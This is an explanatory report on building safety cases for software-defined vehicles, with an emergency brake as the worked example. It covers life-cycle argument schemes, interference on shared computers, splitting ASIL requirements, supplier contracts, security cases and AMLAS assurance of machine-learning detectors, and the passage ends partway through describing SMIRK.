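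The five blocks show how to argue, but not which subclaims to write. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the London self-driving company Wayve, criticise the 2021 templates for lacking a general scheme to guide engineers through every topic, and propose their own with three levels. Their paper uses "SDV" for "self-driving vehicle", so its claims concern automated driving systems, not software-defined vehicles in general.

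Level 1 of the argument replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument then splits into three phases that follow the V-model: requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment. Verification checks the product against its specification, while validation checks that it meets the needs of the people it is for. Engineers use what they learn after deployment to revise the requirements and the tests.

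Level 2 splits each phase into stages taken from published standards:

| Phase | Stages | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Elicitation, analysis, specification, checking, management | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 and ISO/IEC 24766 |
| Verification and validation | Analysis of what to test, planning, design of test cases, preparation of the test environment, execution, closing review | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 |
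| Post-deployment | Operational monitoring, incident and event handling, change management, field update and maintenance | ISO/TS 5083 |

Level 3 applies the same checklist to each of the 15 stages (5 + 6 + 4). The checklist, called 5M1E, comes from factory quality control, where engineers use it to look for the causes of a defect. Its letters stand for man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. Chen and colleagues redefine the terms for safety work, so "material" means documents and data, such as requirements, training images and test results. People use machines and methods to produce this material in an "environment" made up of an organisation's policies and physical conditions.

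Measurement has a special place. In a factory it means inspecting the product, but here it covers the quality of the other five factors, so each of the five gets a measurement claim about its evidence. For the emergency brake, the stage of incident handling might look like this:

| Factor | Claim | Measurement claim |
|---|---|---|
| People | Suitable analysts investigate each report of needless braking | The analysts have the necessary skills |
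| Machines | Suitable software retrieves the car's recordings | The software retrieves them without loss |
| Methods | A suitable procedure leads from a report to a cause | The procedure has passed an audit |
| Materials | The recordings and customer reports are suitable for the analysis | The recordings are complete and carry the right software version |
| Environment | Company policy requires an investigation and protects the data | An outside reviewer has confirmed that staff follow the policy |

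Each stage therefore has ten subcases, five about the factors and five about the measurement of their evidence. The fifteen stages give 150 subcases, which Chen and colleagues call a minimum, not counting defeaters. A diagram of that size would be hard to draw by hand, so they record the case in 15 spreadsheets, one for each of the five factors in each of the three phases. They plan a tool to turn the spreadsheets into diagrams.

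### What the Wayve case study contains

The case study examines AV2.0, Wayve's driving system, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. The paper includes three of the 15 worksheets, which cover materials for the requirements phase, people for the testing phase, and methods for the post-deployment phase. These three worksheets contain 30 of the 150 subcases.

In the requirements elicitation stage, the evidence consists of high-level requirements for the operational design domain and the car's behaviour, along with customers' requirements. Review reports and a stakeholder satisfaction report measure their quality. In the analysis stage, the evidence is the refined requirements, a prioritised list of them, and an analysis report. The management stage adds a requirements traceability matrix, change logs and a version history, each checked by an audit.

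The worksheet marks the two stages in between, specification and checking, as "N/A" because it includes them in analysis. That removes four subcases and leaves 26 with content. It also shows that the stages overlap, although the paper presents its claims as mutually exclusive. The overlap does little harm to safety, but it means that two of the 150 boxes in the form may hold the same document.

The treatment of training data is a more serious weakness. The paper calls the dataset the key artefact for a system like Wayve's, yet the worksheet doesn't list it as evidence. The data appears only through a scoring report from a method called OASISS, which measures the prioritised requirements. The scheme also puts component development in the requirements phase instead of giving it its own. For a neural network, that development includes the training, which largely determines how the car will drive.

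The post-deployment worksheet lists 15 pieces of evidence, all of them documented techniques or processes. Those for monitoring include continuous logging, learning from data across the fleet, statistical checks on performance over time, and threat analysis, while those for change management include impact assessment, retesting and updating the safety case itself. In every row, the measurement evidence is an audit report based on ISO/TS 5083 and the cybersecurity standard. The worksheet includes no rate of near misses and no threshold at which Wayve would take cars off the road. Wayve may well have such figures, but a safety case could satisfy the printed worksheet without them.

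None of the three worksheets has a column for defeaters, although recording them is one of the main ideas of Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues also concede that their measurements are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

Much of the scheme would suit an ordinary software-defined car. The requirements and testing stages come from general software standards and apply unchanged to the emergency brake. ISO/TS 5083 excludes driver assistance, but the brake's manufacturer could still use its four post-deployment stages or, as the paper allows, take similar ones from another standard.

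But two of the checklist's terms could mislead the manufacturer. "Man" means the staff who produce the material, not the driver, and "environment" means the company, not the road. Leaving out the driver may do little harm in a self-driving car, but the emergency brake depends on the driver staying attentive, so its manufacturer would have to add a claim about drivers.

### Process evidence and product evidence

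An audit report on incident handling is process evidence because it concerns how people work, while a measurement of how often the car brakes without cause is product evidence. ISO 26262 likewise describes a product argument as "safety through direct appeal to features of the implemented item", and a process argument as one that appeals to features of development and assessment. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) requires a safety case for an automated vehicle to contain both.

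Process evidence can't be enough because, in MISRA's view, only physical things such as the vehicle and its parts injure people. A procedure can help cause or prevent an injury only through its effect on the car.

Process evidence is still useful because it is available before the car has driven far enough to produce statistics, and because it can reveal weaknesses that no test was designed to find. If nobody checked the labels on the training images, for example, a reviewer has reason to distrust the detector even after good test results.

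Most of the lower claims in the Warwick and Wayve scheme are about processes. A typical one is "The Test Planning is Appropriate". Concluding from 150 such claims that the vehicle is safe requires the further claim that well-run activities produce a safe vehicle, which is false whenever a competent team overlooks something. The scheme's protection against such oversights is the Level 1 side claim that the requirements are complete and correct, so in effect its handling of missing hazards depends entirely on that claim.

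None of the five requirements stages is a hazard analysis. The paper mentions hazard analysis mainly as a way to assess changes after deployment. The older templates by Bloomfield and colleagues have no life-cycle scheme, but they include a separate template for hazard analysis, with claims that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. A reviewer could also use the seven criteria for judging the content of a case in Chowdhury's doctoral thesis, *Assurance Case Templates* (2021). The quality of the hazard analysis and the argument for completeness are separate criteria, so a tidy structure can't make up for a poor list of hazards.

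The scheme also omits manufacturing from the life cycle. If a factory mounts the brake's camera two degrees off, the detector may place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the road. Every car from that production line would have the fault, even if the requirements and design tests were flawless.

Teams that leave the safety case to the end tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have already collected, as Loba, Graubohm and colleagues warn in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), citing earlier work by Hobbs and others. A form with 150 boxes could encourage this, since a company can fill many of the boxes with documents it already keeps.

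As an alternative, Loba and Graubohm take up Tim Kelly's older proposal to write the argument in three successive versions. Engineers write a preliminary version after reviewing the requirements, an interim one after the first design and validation work, and an operational one before the system enters service. A team working on the emergency brake would then know what evidence it needs about needless braking early enough to change the camera.

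### Other ways to divide the claim

MISRA's 2024 white paper divides the safety claim in two ways. The first is by the elements of personal transport: the driver and passengers, the road network with its supporting services, and the vehicle. The second is by stage of the vehicle's life: development, manufacturing, operation with maintenance, and decommissioning. This second division is broader than Chen and colleagues' scheme at both ends of the life cycle, since it covers people working in factories and scrapyards as well as those on the road.

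MISRA also words claims about parts differently from claims about vehicles. A claim about the whole vehicle can refer to harm to people. A camera supplier often can't know how its part will affect the car's behaviour, so its claims concern failures and deviations from the specification. MISRA acknowledges that when the safety claim is divided between parties, no organisation is responsible for the whole, so nobody checks that the road authority and the carmaker have made compatible assumptions.

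Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, publish the first nine levels of a template for self-driving vehicles. It came out of their work at Edge Case Research, a safety company in Pittsburgh, and rests on three pillars:

- "Live It Right" covers the organisation and its safety culture.
- "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing.
- "Operate It Right" covers the vehicle in use.

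In the second pillar, engineers begin with loss events, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and work back to the hazards that could lead to them. For each hazard they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the causes that could combine to produce it, and estimate how often each cause will occur. The third pillar includes the claim that these estimates match what happens on the road. Wagner and Carlan require measurements for this claim because audits cover what goes into an operation, not what comes out of it. If the emergency brake's fault tree allowed for one false pedestrian detection per 100,000 kilometres and the fleet reported ten, the claim would fail even if the company had followed every procedure.

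The published levels are still mostly about processes, as Wagner and Carlan acknowledge, and they don't yet cover cybersecurity. A manufacturer that used the template for the emergency brake would have to add an argument about attacks through the update channel.

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks and cars, divides its top claim by the circumstances in which harm could occur. In the January 2023 version, the vehicle must be acceptably safe in normal operation ("proficient"), when something has failed ("fail-safe"), and during foreseeable misuse or unavoidable events ("resilient"). Two more claims concern the company, which must resolve the safety issues it identifies ("continuously improving") and be trustworthy. According to Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, these five principles are meant to cover all of the top claim.

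The first three would suit the emergency brake well, because they separate functional insufficiencies from malfunctions and misuse. But outsiders can't judge how well Aurora supports them, because the company has published only the top four levels of claims and none of the evidence. Aurora reports that the full framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence.

*Introducing a Novel System Engineering Framework* (El Badaoui, Jame-Elizebeth and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Warwick, sets out a four-step method based on control for both driver assistance and automated driving. Engineers first identify everyone and everything with a part in the vehicle's safety, from hardware and software to suppliers and governments. They then draw a nested control structure, which shows who or what controls what, list the assumptions behind it, and monitor those assumptions for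 as long as the vehicle is in use. El Badaoui and colleagues use "SDV" for "software-defined vehicle", although three of them also worked on the paper with Wayve, where it means something else.

For the emergency brake, one of the listed assumptions would be that the central computer delivers 30 images a second. The car could count the images and report a shortfall after an update. Such a list covers what teams and companies assume about each other's work, which is easy to lose when each team argues only for its own part. It isn't a safety case, though, because it doesn't argue that the car is safe if all the assumptions hold.

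### The emergency brake, divided twice

A car's emergency brake can trigger wrongly even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, if a delivery van ahead on a motorway has a life-size photograph of a runner on its rear doors, the brake's detector may classify the photograph as a person in the road, causing the car to brake hard.

Suppose a manufacturer divides its safety case by life-cycle stage. The requirements team consulted drivers and regulators and wrote that the brake must not apply full force without an obstacle. Competent testers checked this on an empty track, under bridges and among shadows, and the car passed. The company also has a good procedure for investigating complaints. All the claims about these activities can be true even if nobody considered that the car might brake for a photograph on a van. The complaints procedure will probably reveal the problem, but only after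 customers' cars have braked for such a photograph.

If the safety claim is divided by hazard, "the car brakes without cause" has its own branch. The engineers must list what could lead to it, including the detector reporting a person who isn't there. They can then easily identify statues, reflections and pictures on vehicles as possible triggers. The team prints life-size figures, drives behind them on a track, and corrects the detector until the car no longer brakes for them. The team's report is product evidence about the hazard itself.

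Now suppose that the developers retrain the detector three weeks after those tests and ship the new version as release 1.0. The report is accurate, but it describes different software. Nothing in the list of hazards would lead a reviewer to notice this, whereas a life-cycle case should contain a check that the tested version is the one on sale. The two divisions lead engineers to find different problems:

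| Problem | Case divided by life cycle | Case divided by hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The brake reacts to a photograph on a van | Found only if someone happens to raise it | Likely to come up among the causes of needless braking |
| Engineers tested an earlier version of the detector | A check of version records should reveal it | The test report looks valid |
| Nobody reads customers' complaints | The incident-handling stage reveals it | No claim covers it |
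| The factory mounts the camera at the wrong angle | Missed in the Warwick and Wayve scheme, found in a scheme with a manufacturing phase | Found if the team lists misalignment as a cause |
| A hazard that nobody has imagined | Missed before release | Missed before release |

The manufacturer can combine the two. Loba and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on safety cases that separates the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. Everything in the risk argument must have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. A tester's qualifications have no such role, but they are a reason to trust the test report, so they belong in the confidence argument. Applied to the van, the rule gives a structure like this:

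- Claim: Release 1.0 does not brake hard for pictures of people on vehicles.
  - Evidence: results of the track tests with printed figures.
    - Side claim: The tested software is release 1.0.
      - Evidence: version records from the test car and the factory.
    - Side claim: The printed figures resemble the pictures that real vehicles carry.
      - Evidence: a survey of vehicles on public roads.

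The measurement claims of Chen and colleagues fit well into the lower levels of this structure. They support particular results about particular hazards, rather than filling general boxes for "test execution". One version record can support many hazards at once, so the case need not grow as fast as the list of hazards. However, the number of subcases is no longer fixed in advance, so a manager can't tell how much work remains by counting filled boxes.

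The last row of the table remains a problem for the combined case. Engineers can reduce it by turning the limits of their list into assumptions they monitor. For example, they might assume that fewer than one in a hundred hard stops has a cause that isn't on the list. If investigators then find a cluster of stops behind vans from a single company, they know the assumption is in doubt, even if nobody had thought of photographs as a cause.

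## How does the case cover functions that share computers and suppliers?

The third subclaim about the emergency brake is that no other software on the central computer, and no attacker, can trigger or disable it. In older cars, separate control units provided much of the support for this claim. A crash in the navigation unit could not overwrite the brake unit's memory or use up its processor time, because each unit had its own. On a central computer, the navigation and brake software may share a processor, memory and a network, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate the separation that the hardware used to provide.

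Engineers call a computer that runs programs with different safety ratings a mixed-criticality system. *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* (2024), published by AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software, explains that ISO 26262 gives the manufacturer two options. The manufacturer can develop all the software on the machine to the highest rating that any part needs, or show that lower-rated parts do not interfere with higher-rated ones. Since the brake has an ASIL D requirement, the first option would mean building the map display as rigorously as the brakes. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) warns that the second option can be a big challenge in a centralised design.

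A manufacturer can also keep some of the hardware separate. In the talk that SaRS summarised, Andreas Schmid recommended pairing the powerful central computer with "safety islands". These are simpler processors with predictable timing that run the higher-rated monitoring and fallback functions. The emergency brake's detector could then run on the central computer while an island checks its braking commands. The safety case still has to cover the central computer, because the detector's commands must reach the island on time.

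### Memory, timing and communication

Freedom from interference means that a fault in one piece of software cannot cause a safety-related failure in another. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, quoted in *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017), counted only failures that spread within "the same item", roughly one function of the vehicle. Read literally, that definition did not cover a navigation program that disturbs the brakes. The 2018 edition also includes failures that spread to other items.

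| Type of interference | What could go wrong | Main safeguards | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Navigation overwrites the position of a pedestrian | Partitions that the hardware enforces | The memory protection settings; tests in which engineers attempt forbidden writes |
| Timing | Navigation keeps shared hardware busy and the brake acts late | Time budgets and watchdogs | Worst-case times under full load; tests with a program that overruns on purpose |
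| Communication | The brake controller receives an old or altered command, or none | A counter, a checksum and a time limit for messages | Tests in which engineers drop, delay, repeat and corrupt messages |

A memory protection unit is a circuit that blocks a program from writing outside its own region of memory. AUTOSAR warns that on some chips the unit is inside one processor core and controls only that core. Other cores and devices that write to memory directly can bypass it. A test that attempts forbidden writes from only one core is therefore weak evidence that memory is protected across the whole computer.

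For timing, the operating system can give each task a budget of processor time and step in when the task exceeds it. A watchdog instead receives a report when the program reaches certain checkpoints, and reacts if the reports come at the wrong time. One of AUTOSAR's checks measures the time between two checkpoints only when the second report arrives, so it misses a program that hangs in between. A late report also doesn't show which task caused the delay. The brake function may be late because an unrelated task held it up, and restarting the brake function would then leave the cause in place.

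Message checks let the brake controller detect a missing or altered command, but they can't supply the right one. The safety case therefore needs a further claim about what the controller does without a valid command, and for how long that is acceptable.

All these safeguards are easier to apply to software with a fixed schedule. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) finds significant challenges on AUTOSAR's newer platform for high-performance computers.

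### Partitions separate memory better than timing

A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The brakes could use a simple real-time system while navigation runs on Linux. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies and concludes that hypervisors running directly on the hardware give the strongest freedom from interference. A hypervisor that runs on top of another operating system can fail when that system crashes.

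Static partitioning hypervisors assign processor cores, memory and devices once, at start-up (*Jiao*, 2026). This wastes capacity when a partition is idle, but it removes unpredictable decisions while the car is driving. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) says such a hypervisor can have a small code base, which should in theory make it easier to certify. Certification matters because a fault in the hypervisor could affect every virtual machine.

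Even with fixed partitions, programs compete for shared parts of the chip, such as the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, measured the effect on a four-core board with a static partitioning hypervisor. An image-processing benchmark took 4.37 milliseconds (ms) alone and 9.83 ms next to a virtual machine that wrote to memory continuously, 2.25 times as long. Reserving half of the cache for the benchmark only reduced the slowdown to 1.80 times, because the programs still shared the route to main memory. Restricting the benchmark to a quarter of the cache made it take 1.45 times as long even when it ran alone.

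Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, tested whether a task met its deadlines on a Raspberry Pi 4. The task multiplied matrices, an operation neural networks use heavily, every 100 ms and had 30 ms to finish. Running alone, it met the deadline in all 100 runs. When the researchers added a program that flooded the memory every 200 ms, the task missed about half of its deadlines, because the two programs overlapped on every second run of the task.

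When a monitor paused the second program during heavy use, the deadline misses stopped. A manufacturer could pause navigation this way, but not steering assistance. The monitor also checked only every 50 ms, an interval longer than the deadline, so 100 runs without a miss don't show that it would always react in time.

Both experiments used programs written to cause as much trouble as possible, on small boards, so the factors don't carry over to a car. A safeguard's benefit may not carry over from one chip to another either. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) tested cache partitioning on three chips, including NVIDIA's Orin. Partitioning helped less on Orin, and some partitions slowed a vision benchmark more than no partitioning did. The likely reason is that Orin has a further cache, which the tests left unpartitioned.

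A remedy for one kind of interference can cause another. Engineers can use an input/output memory management unit, which checks devices' memory accesses, to stop devices from writing into the brake's memory. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) identifies this unit as an overlooked source of delays, because programs in different partitions share it.

### A deadline of 100 milliseconds

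Suppose the emergency brake must issue its braking command within 100 ms of the camera image that shows the danger. Vattes, Mostafaei and Meratnia (2026), in *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles*, use the same deadline in an example. The timing claim holds if

own worst case + worst interference ≤ deadline.

The brake function of release 1.0 takes at most 60 ms from each image's timestamp when it runs alone, and other software adds at most 25 ms. Months later, the navigation team releases a version that draws buildings in 3D and uses the memory far more heavily.

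| | Release 1.0 | With the new navigation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brake function's own worst case | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Worst interference from other software | 25 ms | 45 ms |
| Total | 85 ms | 105 ms |
| Margin before the 100 ms deadline | 15 ms | −5 ms |

The claim is now false, although nobody changed the braking code. If the brake team repeats its tests with nothing else running, it will measure 60 ms again and find nothing wrong. The old interference report doesn't cover the new navigation program.

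A delay of five milliseconds can disable emergency braking, even though a car at 50 km/h travels only 7 centimetres in that time. The brake controller may reject late commands to avoid acting on old information. If every command is late while navigation is redrawing the map, the car has no emergency braking for those seconds.

The interference figure is the hardest of the three to support. If the brake function were as sensitive to interference as the benchmark on Costa and colleagues' board, its time would rise by a factor of 1.80, from 60 ms to 108 ms, even with half the cache reserved. Averages don't help, because rare delays matter most. If the average were 70 ms, well within the deadline, but one image in a thousand took 105 ms, a command would be late about every 33 seconds at 30 images a second.

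Tests show only the longest delay that occurred while they ran. Engineers can instead calculate an upper bound from a model of the hardware, but Costa and colleagues caution that such models often omit some of the shared parts. Vattes and colleagues note that software that records timing competes for the same resources. A test car with recording tools may therefore behave differently from the car on sale.

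Vattes and colleagues note that makers of safety-critical systems used to preserve their timing results by freezing the hardware configuration. The maker of a software-defined vehicle wants to keep changing the software, so it could instead set a fixed limit on delay. For example, all other software together may delay the brake by at most 35 ms, which gives a total of 95 ms. Release 1.0 meets this limit, but the new navigation program does not, and the maker finds this out before the program reaches a customer. Memory bandwidth reservation, which caps how often each program may access memory in a given period, can help enforce the limit. Engineers still have to test the programs together, since two programs that each cause a tolerable delay may together cause an intolerable one.

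### Splitting a requirement between two elements

An ASIL D requirement is expensive to meet with complex software. Part 9 of ISO 26262, which ISO (2018) now lists for revision, allows engineers to divide such a requirement between two redundant elements, each of which can satisfy it alone. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, an ASIL C and an ASIL A, or an ASIL D for one element and ordinary quality management for the other.

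To meet the ASIL D requirement against needless full braking, the manufacturer could let the car brake fully only if the camera's detector and a separate radar both report something ahead. A fault in only one of them then cannot cause needless full braking, so each could have an ASIL B requirement.

ASIL decomposition works only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise both requirements keep the original ASIL D, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Freedom from interference is not enough, because it excludes only failures that spread from one element to the other. The elements can also fail together from a common cause, such as a faulty power supply. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that the standard counts both kinds as dependent failures.

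Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. As an example with invented figures, suppose the camera and the radar each report a false obstacle in one of every 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, they coincide and cause needless full braking in one hour in 100 million. But suppose both programs use the same clock, and a clock fault makes both wrong once in a million hours. Needless full braking then becomes about a hundred times as frequent, and almost all of it comes from the clock, so improving the camera or the radar would barely reduce it.

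Engineers use a dependent failure analysis to look for causes that could make several elements fail together. They list everything the elements share, including power, clocks, memory, software libraries, development tools and the people who wrote the specification. A central computer makes this list longer. For example, if the camera and radar programs run in two virtual machines on the same chip, the list should include the hypervisor.

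The elements can also be wrong together when nothing is broken. If the detector mistakes a photograph of a person on a delivery van for a real person, the radar will seem to confirm the detection because it senses the van at that distance. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the analysis to functional insufficiencies of this kind.

Requiring the camera and radar to agree also means that if the radar misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake fully, even if the camera detected the person. This design makes needless braking rarer but missed pedestrians more common, and the safety case has a separate limit for each.

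### Joining the suppliers' arguments

The camera, the hypervisor and the detector may come from three companies, each of which sells the same product to several carmakers. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. Its developer doesn't know the final vehicle, so it argues that the product is safe under assumed requirements and conditions. The carmaker then has to check whether those assumptions hold in its own car.

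A modular safety case keeps these arguments separate but connects them. In Goal Structuring Notation, each component's argument can be its own module, and a contract module records how the modules fit together (*ACCESS*, 2024). In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), a contract consists of assumptions and a guarantee, and the supplier's module must show that the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022), a paper on factory safety, gives the example of a pressure sensor that performs worse at very low temperatures, which the supplier knows but a buyer will know only if the contract states it.

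For the emergency brake, part of the set of contracts might look like this:

| Module | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The temperature behind the windscreen stays within the stated range | Every image carries a timestamp accurate to 1 ms |
| Central computer | Every program keeps to its memory budget | Other software delays the brake function by at most 35 ms |
| Brake function | Accurate timestamps; at most 35 ms of interference | The braking command follows within 100 ms of the image |

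The carmaker looks for support for each entry in the middle column. The brake function's two assumptions match guarantees from the camera and the central computer. The temperature assumption concerns the car itself, so the carmaker has to support it with measurements from a car parked in the sun. If a new camera comes with the same guarantee under the same assumptions, the brake function's module can stay as it is.

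### A timestamp with two meanings

This check can miss a false assumption. Suppose the camera supplier timestamps each image when the camera finishes sending it, while the brake team assumes the timestamp marks when the picture was taken, 40 ms earlier. Both companies write "timestamp accurate to 1 ms", so the assumption and the guarantee match word for word.

The tests don't reveal the difference either. The supplier compares its timestamps with the end of transmission and finds them accurate. The brake team plays recorded images into its computer, and its own software stamps them with the moment of the picture. In the complete car, release 1.0 takes at most 85 ms from the timestamp and appears to meet its deadline. It takes up to 125 ms from the moment of the picture, and at 50 km/h the car travels about half a metre in the extra 40 ms.

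A track test may not expose this problem, because the car can still stop in time for the dummy if the scenario leaves some margin. A more direct test is to point the camera at a millisecond clock and compare the time in the picture with the timestamp, but engineers will only run it if someone already suspects the problem. The contract should therefore define the event that the timestamp marks, and engineers from both companies should review such definitions together.

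Large vehicles have too many contracts to compare easily by hand. A European project with more than 50 partners is studying whether AI can help to link safety cases across documents, according to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). A tool that compares only wording would miss the difference between the two timestamps, but one that also reads the camera's design documents might detect it.

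### Security as a condition of safety

The safeguards described so far protect mainly against accidental errors. In one version of AUTOSAR's message protection, the sender uses a published method to calculate an 8-bit checksum, which has only 256 possible values. This is useful against electrical noise, but an attacker who can send messages to the brake controller could calculate a correct checksum for a false braking command. To prevent that, the sender needs to authenticate each command with a secret cryptographic key.

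An attacker who takes over the navigation program could make braking commands arrive late by flooding the memory, without sending the brake anything or writing outside the program's own partition. Khelassi and colleagues based one of their test programs on a published attack of this type. A promise by the navigation team to stay below 35 ms is therefore not enough. The computer must enforce the limit, because it has to hold for whatever software an attacker might run in that partition.

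ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity case, which argues that the product is secure enough. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) studied the draft standard and the needs of two Swedish manufacturers, one of cars and one of trucks. It found that earlier research had not examined how a manufacturer should work with suppliers on such a case or update it. Both gaps matter for the emergency brake, since an attacker could enter through any supplier's component.

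CASCADE, the method that Mazen Mohamad develops in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, follows the standard and starts from assets, the things worth protecting. For the emergency brake, the argument could run as follows:

1. The asset is the braking command.
2. The security goals are that nobody can forge the command or block it.
3. One threat is a forged command from a navigation program that an attacker controls.
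4. The attack path leads from the car's mobile connection through navigation to the internal network.
5. The requirement is that the brake controller accepts only authenticated commands.
6. The evidence is a test in which specialists try to send forged ones.

A later thesis, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), explains that CASCADE divides the case into blocks so that different people can write them at different stages of development. Security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer judged the method suitable for the company's development process. Their judgment is evidence that engineers could use it, but does not show that they would find more of the important attacks.

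The safety case can include the result as a subcase, as long as "safe" has the same meaning in both cases. A security team may consider a blocked command acceptable because the car then behaves like one without an emergency brake, while the safety team has promised that the brake works. The two teams also have to share the 100 ms. If authenticating the commands adds 6 ms to the brake function's own worst case, the total at the agreed interference limit is 66 + 35 = 101 ms, and the brake's timing claim is no longer true.

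## What must be argued about a machine-learning component?

The safeguards in the previous section can ensure that the pedestrian detector receives every camera image on time, but they cannot ensure that it recognises a person in the image. The emergency brake's safety case therefore needs an argument about what the neural network has learned, which the usual argument for software does not provide.

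### No specification to check against

Engineers first specify what an ordinary program, such as the brake controller, must do and then check the code against that specification. A rule like "ignore any command older than 100 ms" is precise enough that a reviewer can find the lines that implement it and a tester can try commands that are 99 and 101 ms old.

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. People crouch, carry umbrellas, push prams and wear costumes, and any list of features would leave out some of them or include some statues. Developers instead show the network labelled pictures, which largely serve as the specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people want a machine-learning component to do and what its written requirements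 state. They consider vague requirements a particular problem for rare events, such as accidents, that have few examples in the data.

Reading the code doesn't help much either, because a network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small detector has millions of them. The same code could run a network trained to find cats, so a reviewer could approve every line without learning whether the detector recognises children.

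Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a network's answer for one image will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user learns little from such a proof about how the network copes with rain. Tests are more informative, but they cover only a sample of inputs. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) build a safety argument for a self-parking car and acknowledge that nobody can know how a learned detector will respond to every possible input on the road.

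### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, replaces the missing specification with an argument about the component's whole development. The method has six stages, each with a template in Goal Structuring Notation that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | In the stated environment, the component meets the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers gave it | Descriptions of the vehicle, its environment and the component |
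| Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model capture what the designers intended | Expert reviews, or simulations of a system that obeys the requirements |
| Data | The data for training and testing is sufficient | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks of the result |
| Learning | The team chose, tuned and trained the model appropriately | A development log, and tests on data that the team kept out of training |
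| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not seen | Independent tests, mathematical proofs or both |
| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle and during use | Tests of the integrated system, a log of expected errors, and monitoring |

The first stage relies on the assumption that the designers gave the component the right requirements. Under AMLAS, this assumption has to be supported in the vehicle's safety case. If the designers never required the detector to recognise people lying in the road, all six stages can succeed and the car can still run over someone who has fallen.

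In the second stage, engineers must set requirements for performance and robustness. Performance means results such as the share of pedestrians the model detects. Robustness means the model keeps performing when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for example because the road is flooded or a sensor is failing.

Data needs to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the emergency brake, relevant images show the road from the height of the car's own camera, and a complete set covers all the light and weather in the operational design domain. Accurate labels mark where each person is. A balanced set contains enough examples of each group of people, including those who rarely appear in traffic.

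Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A team will rarely have images of every combination, so it must find out which are missing and explain why the system is safe without them.

ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles, also makes data part of the safety argument. According to Chen and colleagues, its life cycle includes checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data. A score like the OASISS score in their Wayve case study can support a claim about data only if the safety case also explains what the score measures and which situations are missing from the data.

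AMLAS requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and test it themselves on the second. An independent team fills the third with difficult cases meant to make the model fail, and keeps it hidden from the developers. If the developers saw a picture of a cyclist in fog that the model had missed, they could train the model to recognise that one picture without making it better at detecting other cyclists in fog.

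After the model is installed in the car, engineers still have to monitor the model's assumptions, such as operation in daylight, and plan what the car will do if one of them fails. They also have to repeat the deployment stage for every later version.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its software and data together with a full AMLAS argument for the part that recognises pedestrians. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, but its openness lets outsiders check the argument against the results. It works as follows:

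1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image.
2. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A few rules remove absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If SMIRK is still confident enough, the car brakes with full force.

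The anomaly detector is a second network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs objects less accurately when they are unlike those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests such an object. SMIRK then does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver.

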